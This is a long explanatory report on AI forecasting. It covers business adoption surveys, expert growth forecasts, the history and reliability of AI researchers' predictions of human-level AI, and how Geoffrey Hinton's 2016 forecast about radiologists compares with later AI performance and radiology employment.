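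Alexander starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. He writes that AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way, and that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer companies' did at the same stage. His middle estimate for AI to make the same transition is therefore ten years. It could take less time because AI can help with its own adoption. A company that adopts computers needs an IT department, security experts and specialist software, but a capable enough AI could do all that work and even plan the staff training. Regulation accounts for almost all of the probability he puts on a transition longer than ten years.

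Both sides therefore expect a delay. Alexander thinks AI will probably surpass the top human experts in most fields before human-level AI has finished spreading. The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI can supply its own complementary investment. An AI system can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. This is a good reason to expect AI to spread through ordinary office work faster than electricity spread through factories. It is a much weaker reason in aviation or medicine, where even a better system needs someone else's approval.

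Electrification is also only one case. The economist Paul Krugman thinks it is a good comparison, but he would give equal weight to the productivity boom after the Second World War, which did not depend on radical new technologies, and to the boom that information technology brought in the 1990s and 2000s, which ended disappointingly early.

### How much people use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about their AI use every two weeks. For the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0 percent of firms with employees said they had used AI in at least one business function, up from 17.3 percent a year earlier (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). Use was higher among firms with at least 250 employees, averaging 40.7 percent over six surveys to early October, as Willison calculated from the Bureau's data (*The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026).

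The wording of the question greatly affects how many firms report using AI. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", and about 12 percent of the largest firms said yes that September. After the Bureau changed this to "any of its business functions", around 30 percent said yes by February 2026. In October 2026 the Bureau replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the government's new name for it, but the overall result barely changed.

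Other sources give much higher numbers because they count different things. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, but this figure comes from the spending records of businesses that use the payments company Ramp. In late 2025, estimates of adoption ranged from 18 percent of firms to 78 percent of the workforce, a figure that counts everyone whose employer used AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) attributes most of this gap to firm size. Firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9 percent of American firms but employ 56 percent of workers.

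All of these figures count even slight use. Several surveys also measured how intensively people use AI. Allen reports a survey of American workers, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) gives results from extra questions in the Census Bureau's business survey. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey of people who had attended a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses. They are not typical of small business owners.

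| Who answered | Any use | More intensive use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| American workers, November 2025 | 41% used generative AI for work | 12% used it daily | Allen |
| American firms, November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% used AI | About 8% used it in more than three business functions | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Executives in four countries | More than two thirds used AI regularly | Average use was 1.5 hours a week | Yotzov and colleagues |
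| Goldman Sachs programme alumni, August 2026 | 86% used AI | 15% had fully integrated it into core operations | The Tribune |

Far fewer people use AI intensively than use it at all, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But daily use at work grew by 32 percent in the year to November 2025, about as fast as use at any frequency. The effects have been small so far, with nine in ten of the executives reporting that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their own firms over the previous three years.

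On the logistic curve, the Census Bureau's figures for firms making any use of AI imply a growth rate of about 0.5 a year between November 2025 and early October 2026, more than three times the rate for factory electricity after 1899. But the comparison favors AI, because a firm counts as a user even if only one employee drafts advertisements with a chatbot, while the figures for factories measure electricity's share of all their power. A fair comparison would need the share of work that AI does.

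Even this official series leaves the date of majority use uncertain. The share of American firms using AI rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 19.5 percent in early May 2026, and then to 24.6 percent in early October. On a logistic curve, the first rise implies a growth rate of about 0.3 a year and the second about 0.7. Half of firms would be using AI by spring 2030 at the slower rate, or by spring 2028 at the faster one.

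The people who decide whether to adopt AI have forecast its spread quite well over short periods. In the winter of 2025–26, firms' answers implied that 22 percent would be using AI within six months. Between mid-May and late July, the surveys found that 20.6 to 21.8 percent were using it. Allen notes that firms' plans at the start of 2025 also matched what happened by that June. These managers needed no special knowledge of AI research, since they were forecasting their own decisions. But six months is short, and plans to try a tool are weak evidence of whether it will take over much of the work.

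### Economic forecasts that start from the same capabilities

When people disagree about AI's economic effects, it is hard to tell whether they disagree about what AI will be able to do or about how those abilities will affect the economy. To separate the two, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked all participants to forecast the economy under the same assumptions about AI's abilities. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took participants about eight hours on average.

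Participants considered three scenarios for 2030:

- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all of the freelance software jobs that would take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and can compress years of research into months or days.

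Karger and colleagues told participants that the scenarios described capabilities, not adoption. A capability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today. This condition removes some disagreement about cost but none about regulation or reorganisation.

The groups had similar expectations about the technology. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance, superforecasters 13 percent and the public 18 percent. Their growth forecasts up to 2030, based on their own views of AI progress, were also similar, with every group's median at 2.4 or 2.5 percent a year. Their growth forecasts for the late 2040s, assuming the rapid scenario, differed much more.

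| Group | Median forecast of annual US growth, 2045–2049 | Same forecast if AI progress is rapid | Typical 80% range if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

An economy doubles in about 20 years at 3.5 percent annual growth and in about 13 years at 5.3 percent. Yet the economists and the AI specialists had the same AI systems in mind. Economists who expected little change cited slow adoption, an ageing population, infrastructure shortages and the history of earlier general-purpose technologies.

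The economists expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. AI would account for about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs. Even over much shorter periods, people can disagree about whether AI will raise or lower employment. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent.

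Karger and colleagues also found that the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came more from different views about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than from different views about how fast AI would progress. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that people mostly agree about the economics and disagree about whether such powerful AI will arrive. Disagreement within each group was also larger than the differences between groups, so you can infer fairly little about someone's forecast from the fact that they work in AI.

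The study by Karger and colleagues is an imperfect test of technical skill. Nearly half of the AI specialists worked on policy, and only about 3 percent of the economists and AI specialists invited completed the survey. The economists who took part were younger and less cited than those invited, although weighting the answers for experience and region made little difference.

The main limitation is that nobody can score these forecasts yet. The first growth forecasts can be scored once the figures for 2025–2029 are complete, and the later ones in about 2050. Forecasts that assume rapid AI progress can be scored only if it happens, which most participants thought unlikely. Until then, the AI specialists' higher forecasts could reflect either a better understanding of what AI will make possible or too little knowledge of what slows its use.

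## AI researchers' dates for human-level AI, 1957 to 2024

AI researchers have been giving dates for human-level AI since the 1950s. The founders' dates have all passed and were far too early. Since 2016, large surveys have collected dates from thousands of less famous researchers. Nobody can score the main forecast in those surveys yet, but some of the shorter-term forecasts can now be checked, and they were too early in some cases and too late in others.

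### The founders' forecasts

In a speech to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon made four forecasts about what computers would do within ten years. He had prepared the speech with Allen Newell, with whom he had built some of the first AI programs, and they published it in 1958 as *Heuristic Problem Solving*.

| Forecast for 1967 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" | IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, thirty years late |
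| A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | Not by 1967 |
| A computer will write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | Hard to judge, but no clear case by 1967 |
| "most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs" | Not by 1967, and not since |

Simon and Newell knew as much about the technology as anyone. Their program Logic Theorist had recently proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. They seem to have made the mistake Kahneman and Klein describe, expecting an impressive start to lead to equally impressive results. In 1967 the best chess program could beat some amateurs in tournaments.

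Simon and Newell's forecast about psychology was partly a forecast of adoption, because psychologists decide what form their theories take. The forecast also allowed for theories in the form of qualitative statements about programs, which makes it harder to score. Simon and Newell were more careful about chess. They recognized that a capable machine might still need an institution's permission to compete, and predicted that the computer would be champion unless the rules kept it out.

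In 1960, Simon forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. People usually date the forecast to 1965, when he reprinted it in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. Even counting from 1965, the twenty years ended in 1985, when computers could do very little of the work that people do.

Marvin Minsky wrote in his 1967 textbook *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would "remain outside the machine's realm". The textbook is a better source for his views than the disputed *Life* quotation. He did not say how long a generation is, but if it is thirty years, the forecast was for 1997 at the latest. By then a computer could beat the world chess champion but could not hold an ordinary conversation.

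These forecasts all erred in the same direction, but polls of larger groups were more cautious. In 2006, the surviving participants of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field got its name, joined other researchers at a conference called AI@50. The organisers asked attendees when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and only 18 percent said within 50 years. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports this result and a smaller poll from 2011, in which the median date for a 50 percent chance of human-level AI was 2050.

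### Ninety-five dated predictions

The best-known study of such predictions as a group is Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing to* (2012). Assistants at the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI, searched books, articles and websites and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range.

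Armstrong and Sotala found that more than a third of the predictions they studied put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whether people made them in the 1960s or the 2000s. They also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts' predictions, and many people have since cited this as evidence that AI researchers have no special knowledge of the future of AI.

That conclusion rested on an error. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts of AI, rechecked the data in 2016 and found that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column that recorded how each person had arrived at the date, which had "expert authority" as a possible entry. They agreed that this was a mistake.

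When AI Impacts regrouped the forecasters, futurists and researchers who worked specifically on artificial general intelligence tended to give earlier dates than other AI researchers. This could be because working on general intelligence makes people too optimistic, but people who already expect it soon are also more likely to choose that work and to publish a date.

Few of the 95 predictions could be scored for accuracy, because most of the dates were still in the future in 2012 and people used "human-level" to mean different things. Also, until human-level AI arrives, the only dates that anyone can prove wrong are those that were too early, such as 1980. A prediction of 2200 may turn out to be far too late, but nobody can show that yet. Any list of failed dates compiled before human-level AI arrives will therefore make the field look too optimistic, even if most of its members are too pessimistic.

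### Four surveys of published researchers

Surveys avoid part of this problem because surveyors choose the people first and then ask them all for a date. Grace has led four such surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, which invited everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) covers the surveys of 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts ran the fourth in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, and the Hungarian business site Portfolio summarised its results.

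The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Some answered a separate question about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

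| Survey | People invited | Responses | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | Half the authors at the same two conferences | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | Authors at six conferences and journals | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | Authors at the same six | 2,052 (10%) | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

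(AI Impacts first published the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059 and later recalculated it. In 2024 it analysed 1,580 of the responses, after removing people it had invited by mistake.)

Between 2016 and 2024, researchers' expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years to 18. Most of the change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Respondents from the original two conferences gave almost the same date as everyone else, so the larger pool of people invited in 2023 does not explain that later drop.

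These revisions are weak evidence that the earlier dates were too late. Forecasters who make full use of what they know should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. The researchers as a group moved their HLMI date earlier three times in a row, though the first time by only one year. Three revisions are too few to prove much, and the later respondents could also be wrong.

A response rate of 10 to 21 percent is normal for a survey of this kind. To avoid hearing only from enthusiasts, AI Impacts kept the invitation vague and, in 2023, paid respondents $50 for about 16 minutes of work, after a trial showed that many more people answered when paid. Only 7.6 percent of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Most of the dates are therefore quick guesses by people who know the technology well but have not studied this question.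 In its *FAQ* on the surveys, AI Impacts recommends treating the dates as rough estimates.

### How the question changes the date

In all four surveys, the researchers put full automation more than fifty years after HLMI. Full automation should come no later than HLMI, because an occupation consists of tasks, and once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too.

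Both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," so respondents who read the question as written were not disagreeing about how fast people would adopt the machines. But some may have overlooked the instruction, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest as one possible explanation in an earlier version of the paper on the 2023 survey. Even specialists can misread the question. Sarma and colleagues, for example, describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

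Other differences between the questions may also have affected the answers. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. People may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. Respondents also had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, before they gave a date for full automation. Thinking about the hardest jobs to automate probably led them to give later dates.

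The effect is very large. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the individual answers from 2023. When the survey asked for the probability within 20 years, the median answer was 30 percent for HLMI and 2 percent for full automation. If both arrive by 2043, the median forecast would get a Brier score of 0.49 for HLMI and 0.96 for full automation, where 1 is the worst possible score. If neither arrives by then, the scores would be 0.09 and 0.0004. The accuracy attributed to AI researchers would therefore depend heavily on which question was scored.

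A smaller change in wording also moved the dates. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of existing, and the other half for the probability that it would exist by certain years. In 2023, respondents who named years put the 50 percent chance 17 years away, while those who named probabilities put it 34 years away. That 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year change in the combined date since 2022.

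The published dates also depend on how AI Impacts combined the answers. It fitted a smooth curve of probability over time to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves. The "50 percent date" is the year in which this average reaches 50 percent, which may not be a date that many people would choose. Adamczewski found that many people put the probability of full automation by 2080 or 2100 near zero, and many others put it near 100 percent. If half of a group is sure that full automation will happen by 2100 and the other half is sure that it won't, the average for 2100 is 50 percent, even though nobody in the group believes that is the probability.

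Adamczewski pooled the answers to the questions about HLMI and full automation and took the median instead of the average. This gave a 20 percent chance by 2048, an even chance by 2073 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. He recommends quoting the range instead of a single year. He also found that the HLMI dates have been reported far more widely than the dates for full automation, so most people who have heard of these surveys know only the earlier dates.

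Despite their technical knowledge, AI researchers contradicted one another on questions that ought to have the same answer, so at least one of the two dates must be badly wrong. These results don't show that technical knowledge makes forecasts worse, because AI Impacts did not ask a comparison group the same questions.

### Scoring the shorter forecasts

The surveys also asked when AI would be able to do particular tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not any of them chose to. Many of the dates given in the 2016 survey have passed. The eight tasks below have fairly clear outcomes, though the year AI reached human level is a matter of judgment for several of them.

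| Task | Survey | Even chance by | What happened | Researchers' date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2016 | Early 2020 | Reached in 2019 | About right |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop employee | 2016 | Early 2022 | Not reached by then | Too early |
| Build any Lego set from the instructions, using general-purpose robots | 2016 | Late 2024 | Not reached by then | Too early |
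| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 2016 | Early 2024 | Reached in about 2022 | Too late |
| Write clear Python code for simple algorithms | 2016 | Mid-2024 | Reached in about 2021 | Too late |
| Write a high school history essay that gets a high grade | 2016 | Early 2026 | Reached by early 2023 | Too late |
| Build a website that handles payments, from scratch | 2023 | 2028 | Reached by about 2025 | Too late |
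| Find and fix a security flaw in widely used open-source software | 2023 | 2028–2033 | Reached by 2025 | Too late |

In 2019 the program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker, though it never played in the World Series of Poker. OpenAI's Codex could write simple Python functions from a description in 2021, and OpenAI released its speech recognition system Whisper in 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could then write the history essay easily. In August 2025, in the final of a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems working without human help found real flaws in open-source software and fixed some of them.

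Robots did much worse than the researchers expected. SpeedFolding, one of the fastest laundry-folding systems of 2022, folded 30 to 40 garments an hour, far fewer than a shop employee. In 2016 the researchers expected robots to fold laundry four years before AI could write a good history essay, but AI learned to write the essay first.

The researchers were too optimistic about robots and too pessimistic about language and code. No simple correction, such as adding five years to every date, would have fixed both errors. The most likely explanation is that the methods changed. The design behind today's language models dates from 2017, a year after the first survey, and it helped with text much sooner than with folding shirts. Knowing the methods of 2016 did little to help researchers predict which tasks a new method would make easy.

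The two tasks from 2023 need some caution because their dates are still in the future, so they can be scored now only if AI reached them early. The 95 predictions had the opposite problem, since only dates that were too early could fail. The six tasks from 2016 are a fairer test because all their dates have passed. AI reached four of them before the researchers' date and missed the date for two. This is about as good as one could expect from dates meant to have an even chance of being too early or too late. The sample is small, with six tasks and only 30 to 42 people behind each date, but the results do not support the idea that AI researchers habitually promise too much too soon.

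The researchers also did not become steadily more optimistic about such tasks. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks in the 2016 survey with those in later surveys and found that the dates for 15 had become later. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for 21 of 32 tasks became earlier, and the average change across all 32 was one year earlier. The dates for HLMI moved much more, which is odd if the researchers based them on the tasks HLMI includes.

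The researchers expected their own job to be among the last that machines could take over. In 2016 their median forecast for a machine that could replace an AI researcher was between 80 and 124 years away, depending on where the respondents had studied, compared with between 31 and 46 years for surgeons. When the 2023 survey asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, more people named one in computing or mathematics than in any other category.

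Those dates now look much too late. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) collects evidence that leading AI companies have handed almost all the work of carrying out research to AI, including writing most of the code. In November 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 AI workdays for every human workday. People still choose much of the research and supervise it, so AI has not fully automated the job. But in 2023 the researchers expected AI to need until 2035 to replicate a machine learning paper and until 2042 to research and write a good one, and both dates look far too late. Their dates for mathematics were too.

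People may expect their own work to be automated later than it will be because they know its difficulties better than those of other jobs. AI Impacts didn't ask surgeons about surgery, so we don't know whether surgeons would make a similar forecast about their own work. The researchers could also have been wrong about AI research because it consists largely of language and code, and they were too pessimistic about those areas in general.

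### Citations and seniority

The surveys are also relevant to claim 2, that the most skilled researchers forecast worst. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues found that neither citations nor years since starting a doctorate predicted a person's date for HLMI. Researchers with citations one standard deviation above the average (on a logarithmic scale) expected a wait about 10 percent shorter, but the uncertainty ranges from 30 percent shorter to 17 percent longer. In the 2023 survey, citations and time in the field again had no significant effect.

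Forecasts varied far more with where respondents had studied than with how often they had been cited. In 2016, respondents with a first degree from Asia gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with a first degree from North America. In 2023, respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. These groups belonged to the same profession and had published at the same conferences, so something other than technical skill must explain much of the difference. The wording of the question also had a larger effect than citations did.

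Nobody yet knows whose forecasts are right, but this comparison is still relevant to accuracy. A group's average Brier score on a single question depends only on the outcome and the probabilities its members gave. If highly cited and little-cited researchers give the same spread of probabilities, they will get the same average score whether HLMI arrives in 2030 or never. The surveys are therefore evidence against claim 2 on this question, but only weak evidence, because the 2023 comparison of citations had just 53 to 63 people in each quarter of the sample and could easily have missed a moderate difference.

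The shorter forecasts could provide a more direct test. Grace and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that the tasks expected within ten years would eventually show how reliable individual experts were. But the surveys gave each person only a few tasks (four in 2023) to keep the questionnaire short. One person's record on four tasks is mostly luck, so a useful test would have to combine the records of many people with similar citation counts and adjust for how hard their tasks were.

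In the 2023 survey, 58 percent of all respondents put at least a 5 percent chance on HLMI having an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The share was 59 percent among those with at least 1,000 citations, 56 percent among those with at least 10,000, and 48 percent among those who had spent 20 years or more in their current field. These figures describe opinions about risk. They don't show whether senior researchers forecast more accurately, although people sometimes cite them as if they did.

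Highly cited researchers were also less likely to take part. AI Impacts compared random samples of people who had and hadn't answered the 2023 survey. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people working in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents. In the 2016 survey, non-respondents averaged 4,528 citations and respondents averaged 2,741.

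Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented for another reason. AI Impacts finds people through their publications, and Portfolio notes that these companies have published less and less in the journals and at the conferences AI Impacts uses. A researcher who works on the most advanced models but publishes nothing would not be invited.

Their absence may have made the survey dates later. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI would lead to explosive growth. Early access to new systems should help company researchers forecast capability, but they also have money and reputations that depend on rapid progress. People who expect rapid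 progress are also more likely to join such companies.

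## Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton's research on neural networks underlies most of today's AI and earned him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. He also made the best-known failed forecast about AI and jobs. In 2016 he said that AI would soon outperform radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical images, and that people should stop training them. Ten years later, hospitals cannot find enough radiologists, but AI has come much closer to matching them at reading scans than people who joke about Hinton's forecast imply.

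### What Hinton said

Hinton made the forecast in Toronto, at a conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. The University of Toronto's *2016 marks important turning point for artificial intelligence* (2016) reports that he received an award there with Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, two other pioneers of the field. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He called it "completely obvious" that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", though he added that it might take ten. (Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers.) He argued that the software would get far more experience than any doctor, and that there were already plenty of radiologists. He compared a radiologist to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down.

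The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton's expertise covers whether software can diagnose from an image, but how many radiologists a country should train depends on many things outside that expertise.

The advice also depended on timing, because training takes so long. A doctor who wrote about the forecast for The New Republic was an undergraduate in 2016 and was still in the second year of specialist training when Hinton won the Nobel Prize. Stopping training in 2016 would have made sense only if hospitals would need far fewer radiologists in the 2020s and for decades afterwards.

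Hinton did not say what deep learning would do better than radiologists. He later said he had meant only image analysis, which is the reading most favourable to him.

### Can AI read scans better than radiologists?

By 2021, the earlier of Hinton's two dates, AI matched or beat radiologists at a few common tasks. CheXNet, a 2017 system, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, first published in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025. *ESR Essentials*, guidance from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a system that outperformed 61 percent of 101 radiologists at finding breast cancer in mammograms (breast X-rays).

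Those 101 radiologists were taking part in experiments. When researchers compared AI with the decisions radiologists had made in ordinary screening, the two did about equally well. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, for example, reports that at the same rate of false alarms, an AI system detected 68.3 percent of cancers and the first radiologist to read the mammogram detected 68.6 percent. Experiments may also be a poor measure of how well radiologists perform in practice. Mousa cites a study of 27 radiologists that found essentially no correlation between their accuracy on a test set and with real patients.

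But each of these systems looked for one kind of abnormality in one kind of image, while a radiologist has to notice whatever is there. By that broader standard, Hinton's five-year forecast was clearly wrong, and AI was still far behind radiologists in 2025. *Radiology's Last Exam* (RadLE) is a benchmark that tests how well general-purpose AI models diagnose difficult cases without being told what to look for.

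| Test | Best AI result | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cases, September 2025 | 30% correct (GPT-5) | 83% correct |
| Same 50 cases, November 2025 | 57% correct (Gemini 3 Pro, average of three runs) | 83% correct |
| 200 cases, July 2026 | 758 points (Claude Fable 5) | 988.7 points |

The September results come from *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025). Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported the first model to beat trainee radiologists, who got 45 percent right. The 2026 version, described in The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, uses a different scoring system in which a confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The best model was nearly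 as accurate as the radiologists but scored fewer points, because AI models gave too many wrong answers with high confidence.

Specialised systems have also become broader. In November 2026, Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* reported results for models that draft findings from a whole scan, the patient's earlier scans and clinical details. The company ran them on 237,905 scans that radiologists had already interpreted without AI. For all 50 conditions it checked, the models found important abnormalities that the original reports had missed, and their drafts contained clinically significant errors about as often as the radiologists' reports, or less often. Radiologists still review and sign every report, and the models do not yet have regulatory approval.

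Hinton's estimate of five years was therefore much too short, but ten years was nearly right. By late 2026, AI could match radiologists at reading many kinds of scan, though it was still worse at recognising when it might be wrong.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence from real patients comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that enrolled 105,934 Swedish women between April 2021 and December 2022. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. For the other half, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

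| | AI with radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round. The third row follows from the first two, since 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) is about 80.5 percent. Radiologists with AI also did 44 percent less reading.

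The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to show that AI support was no more than 20 percent worse, and the upper end of the interval is just within that limit.

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so the study tested radiologists working with AI rather than AI working alone. The saving in work also depends on the Swedish practice of having two radiologists read each mammogram. In the United States, usually only one radiologist does, so there is no second reading to eliminate.

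We also don't know whether the women who had AI-supported screening will live longer. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. Overdiagnosis could raise the share of cancers detected without helping anyone. But the improvement was in invasive cancers and not in the earliest, non-invasive kind, which makes overdiagnosis a less likely explanation.

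### Results in other hospitals

A system that works in one hospital may do much worse in another with different scanners, patients and record-keeping. Mousa reports that performance can fall by up to 20 percentage points when researchers test a system on data from other hospitals. Of the systems approved in the United States in 2024 whose developers stated the number of test sites, 38 percent had been tested at only one. A radiologist told Mousa about a system that mistook surgical staples for bleeding.

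Larger and more varied tests have given better results. Hall (2026), in *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI*, describes an international study of a system for detecting prostate cancer. The system reached an AUC of 89 percent on outside data, which means it would score a random patient with cancer higher than a random patient without it 89 percent of the time. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites two non-randomised studies of AI in breast screening in which detection rose by 17 and 18 percent, not far below the 29 percent increase in the Swedish trial.

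### What happened to radiologists' jobs

Hinton's advice turned out badly. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital group, employed 55 percent more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. The table adds a starting figure from The Decoder, pay figures from Mousa, training places from the radiology news site AuntMinnie (2026), and British numbers that the law firm Boyes Turner took from the Royal College of Radiologists.

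| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists at the Mayo Clinic | About 260 (2016) | More than 400 (2025) |
| Average income of US radiologists | About $350,000 (2015) | $520,000 (2025) |
| US training places in diagnostic radiology | 1,129 (2022) | 1,239 (2026) |
| Consultant radiologists in the UK | 4,509 (2023) | 4,699 (2024) |

Radiologists' real income rose by only about a tenth over the same decade, because American consumer prices went up by more than a third. Other surveys give higher pay figures for 2025, such as the $571,000 that Fortune (2026) reports.

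Vacancy rates for radiologists in the United States reached a record in 2025. American programmes offered 1,478 radiology training places in 2026, including places in interventional radiology, in which doctors use imaging to guide procedures. That was 5 percent more than the year before, although Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports fewer applicants. From 2022 to 2026, programmes filled more than 5,800 places in diagnostic radiology through the main national matching scheme, although Hinton had advised that they stop training radiologists.

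Britain has a worse shortage. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts it at 32 percent, or 2,313 full-time consultants, and estimates that the shortfall has more than doubled in a decade. The college campaigns for more training places and has changed how it calculates the shortage, so the exact trend is uncertain. But demand for complex scans has been growing by 5.9 percent a year, and the number of radiologists by only 3.9 percent. Hinton's remark that there were already plenty of radiologists was wrong about Britain, regardless of what AI could do.

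### Why better software did not replace radiologists

Reading scans is part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching.

If AI halved the time a radiologist spends reading scans, it would save 18 percent of the working day. The same radiologist could then handle about 22 percent more scans (1/0.82 ≈ 1.22), assuming the other duties grow in step with the number of scans. At the British growth rate of 5.9 percent a year, demand would grow by that much in about three and a half years. Even if AI did all the reading, the remaining 64 percent of the work would still need a radiologist, and demand would match the added capacity in about eight years.

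These results depend heavily on the 36 percent figure. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read scans. If a radiologist reads scans for 90 percent of the day, fully automating that task would remove nearly the whole job.

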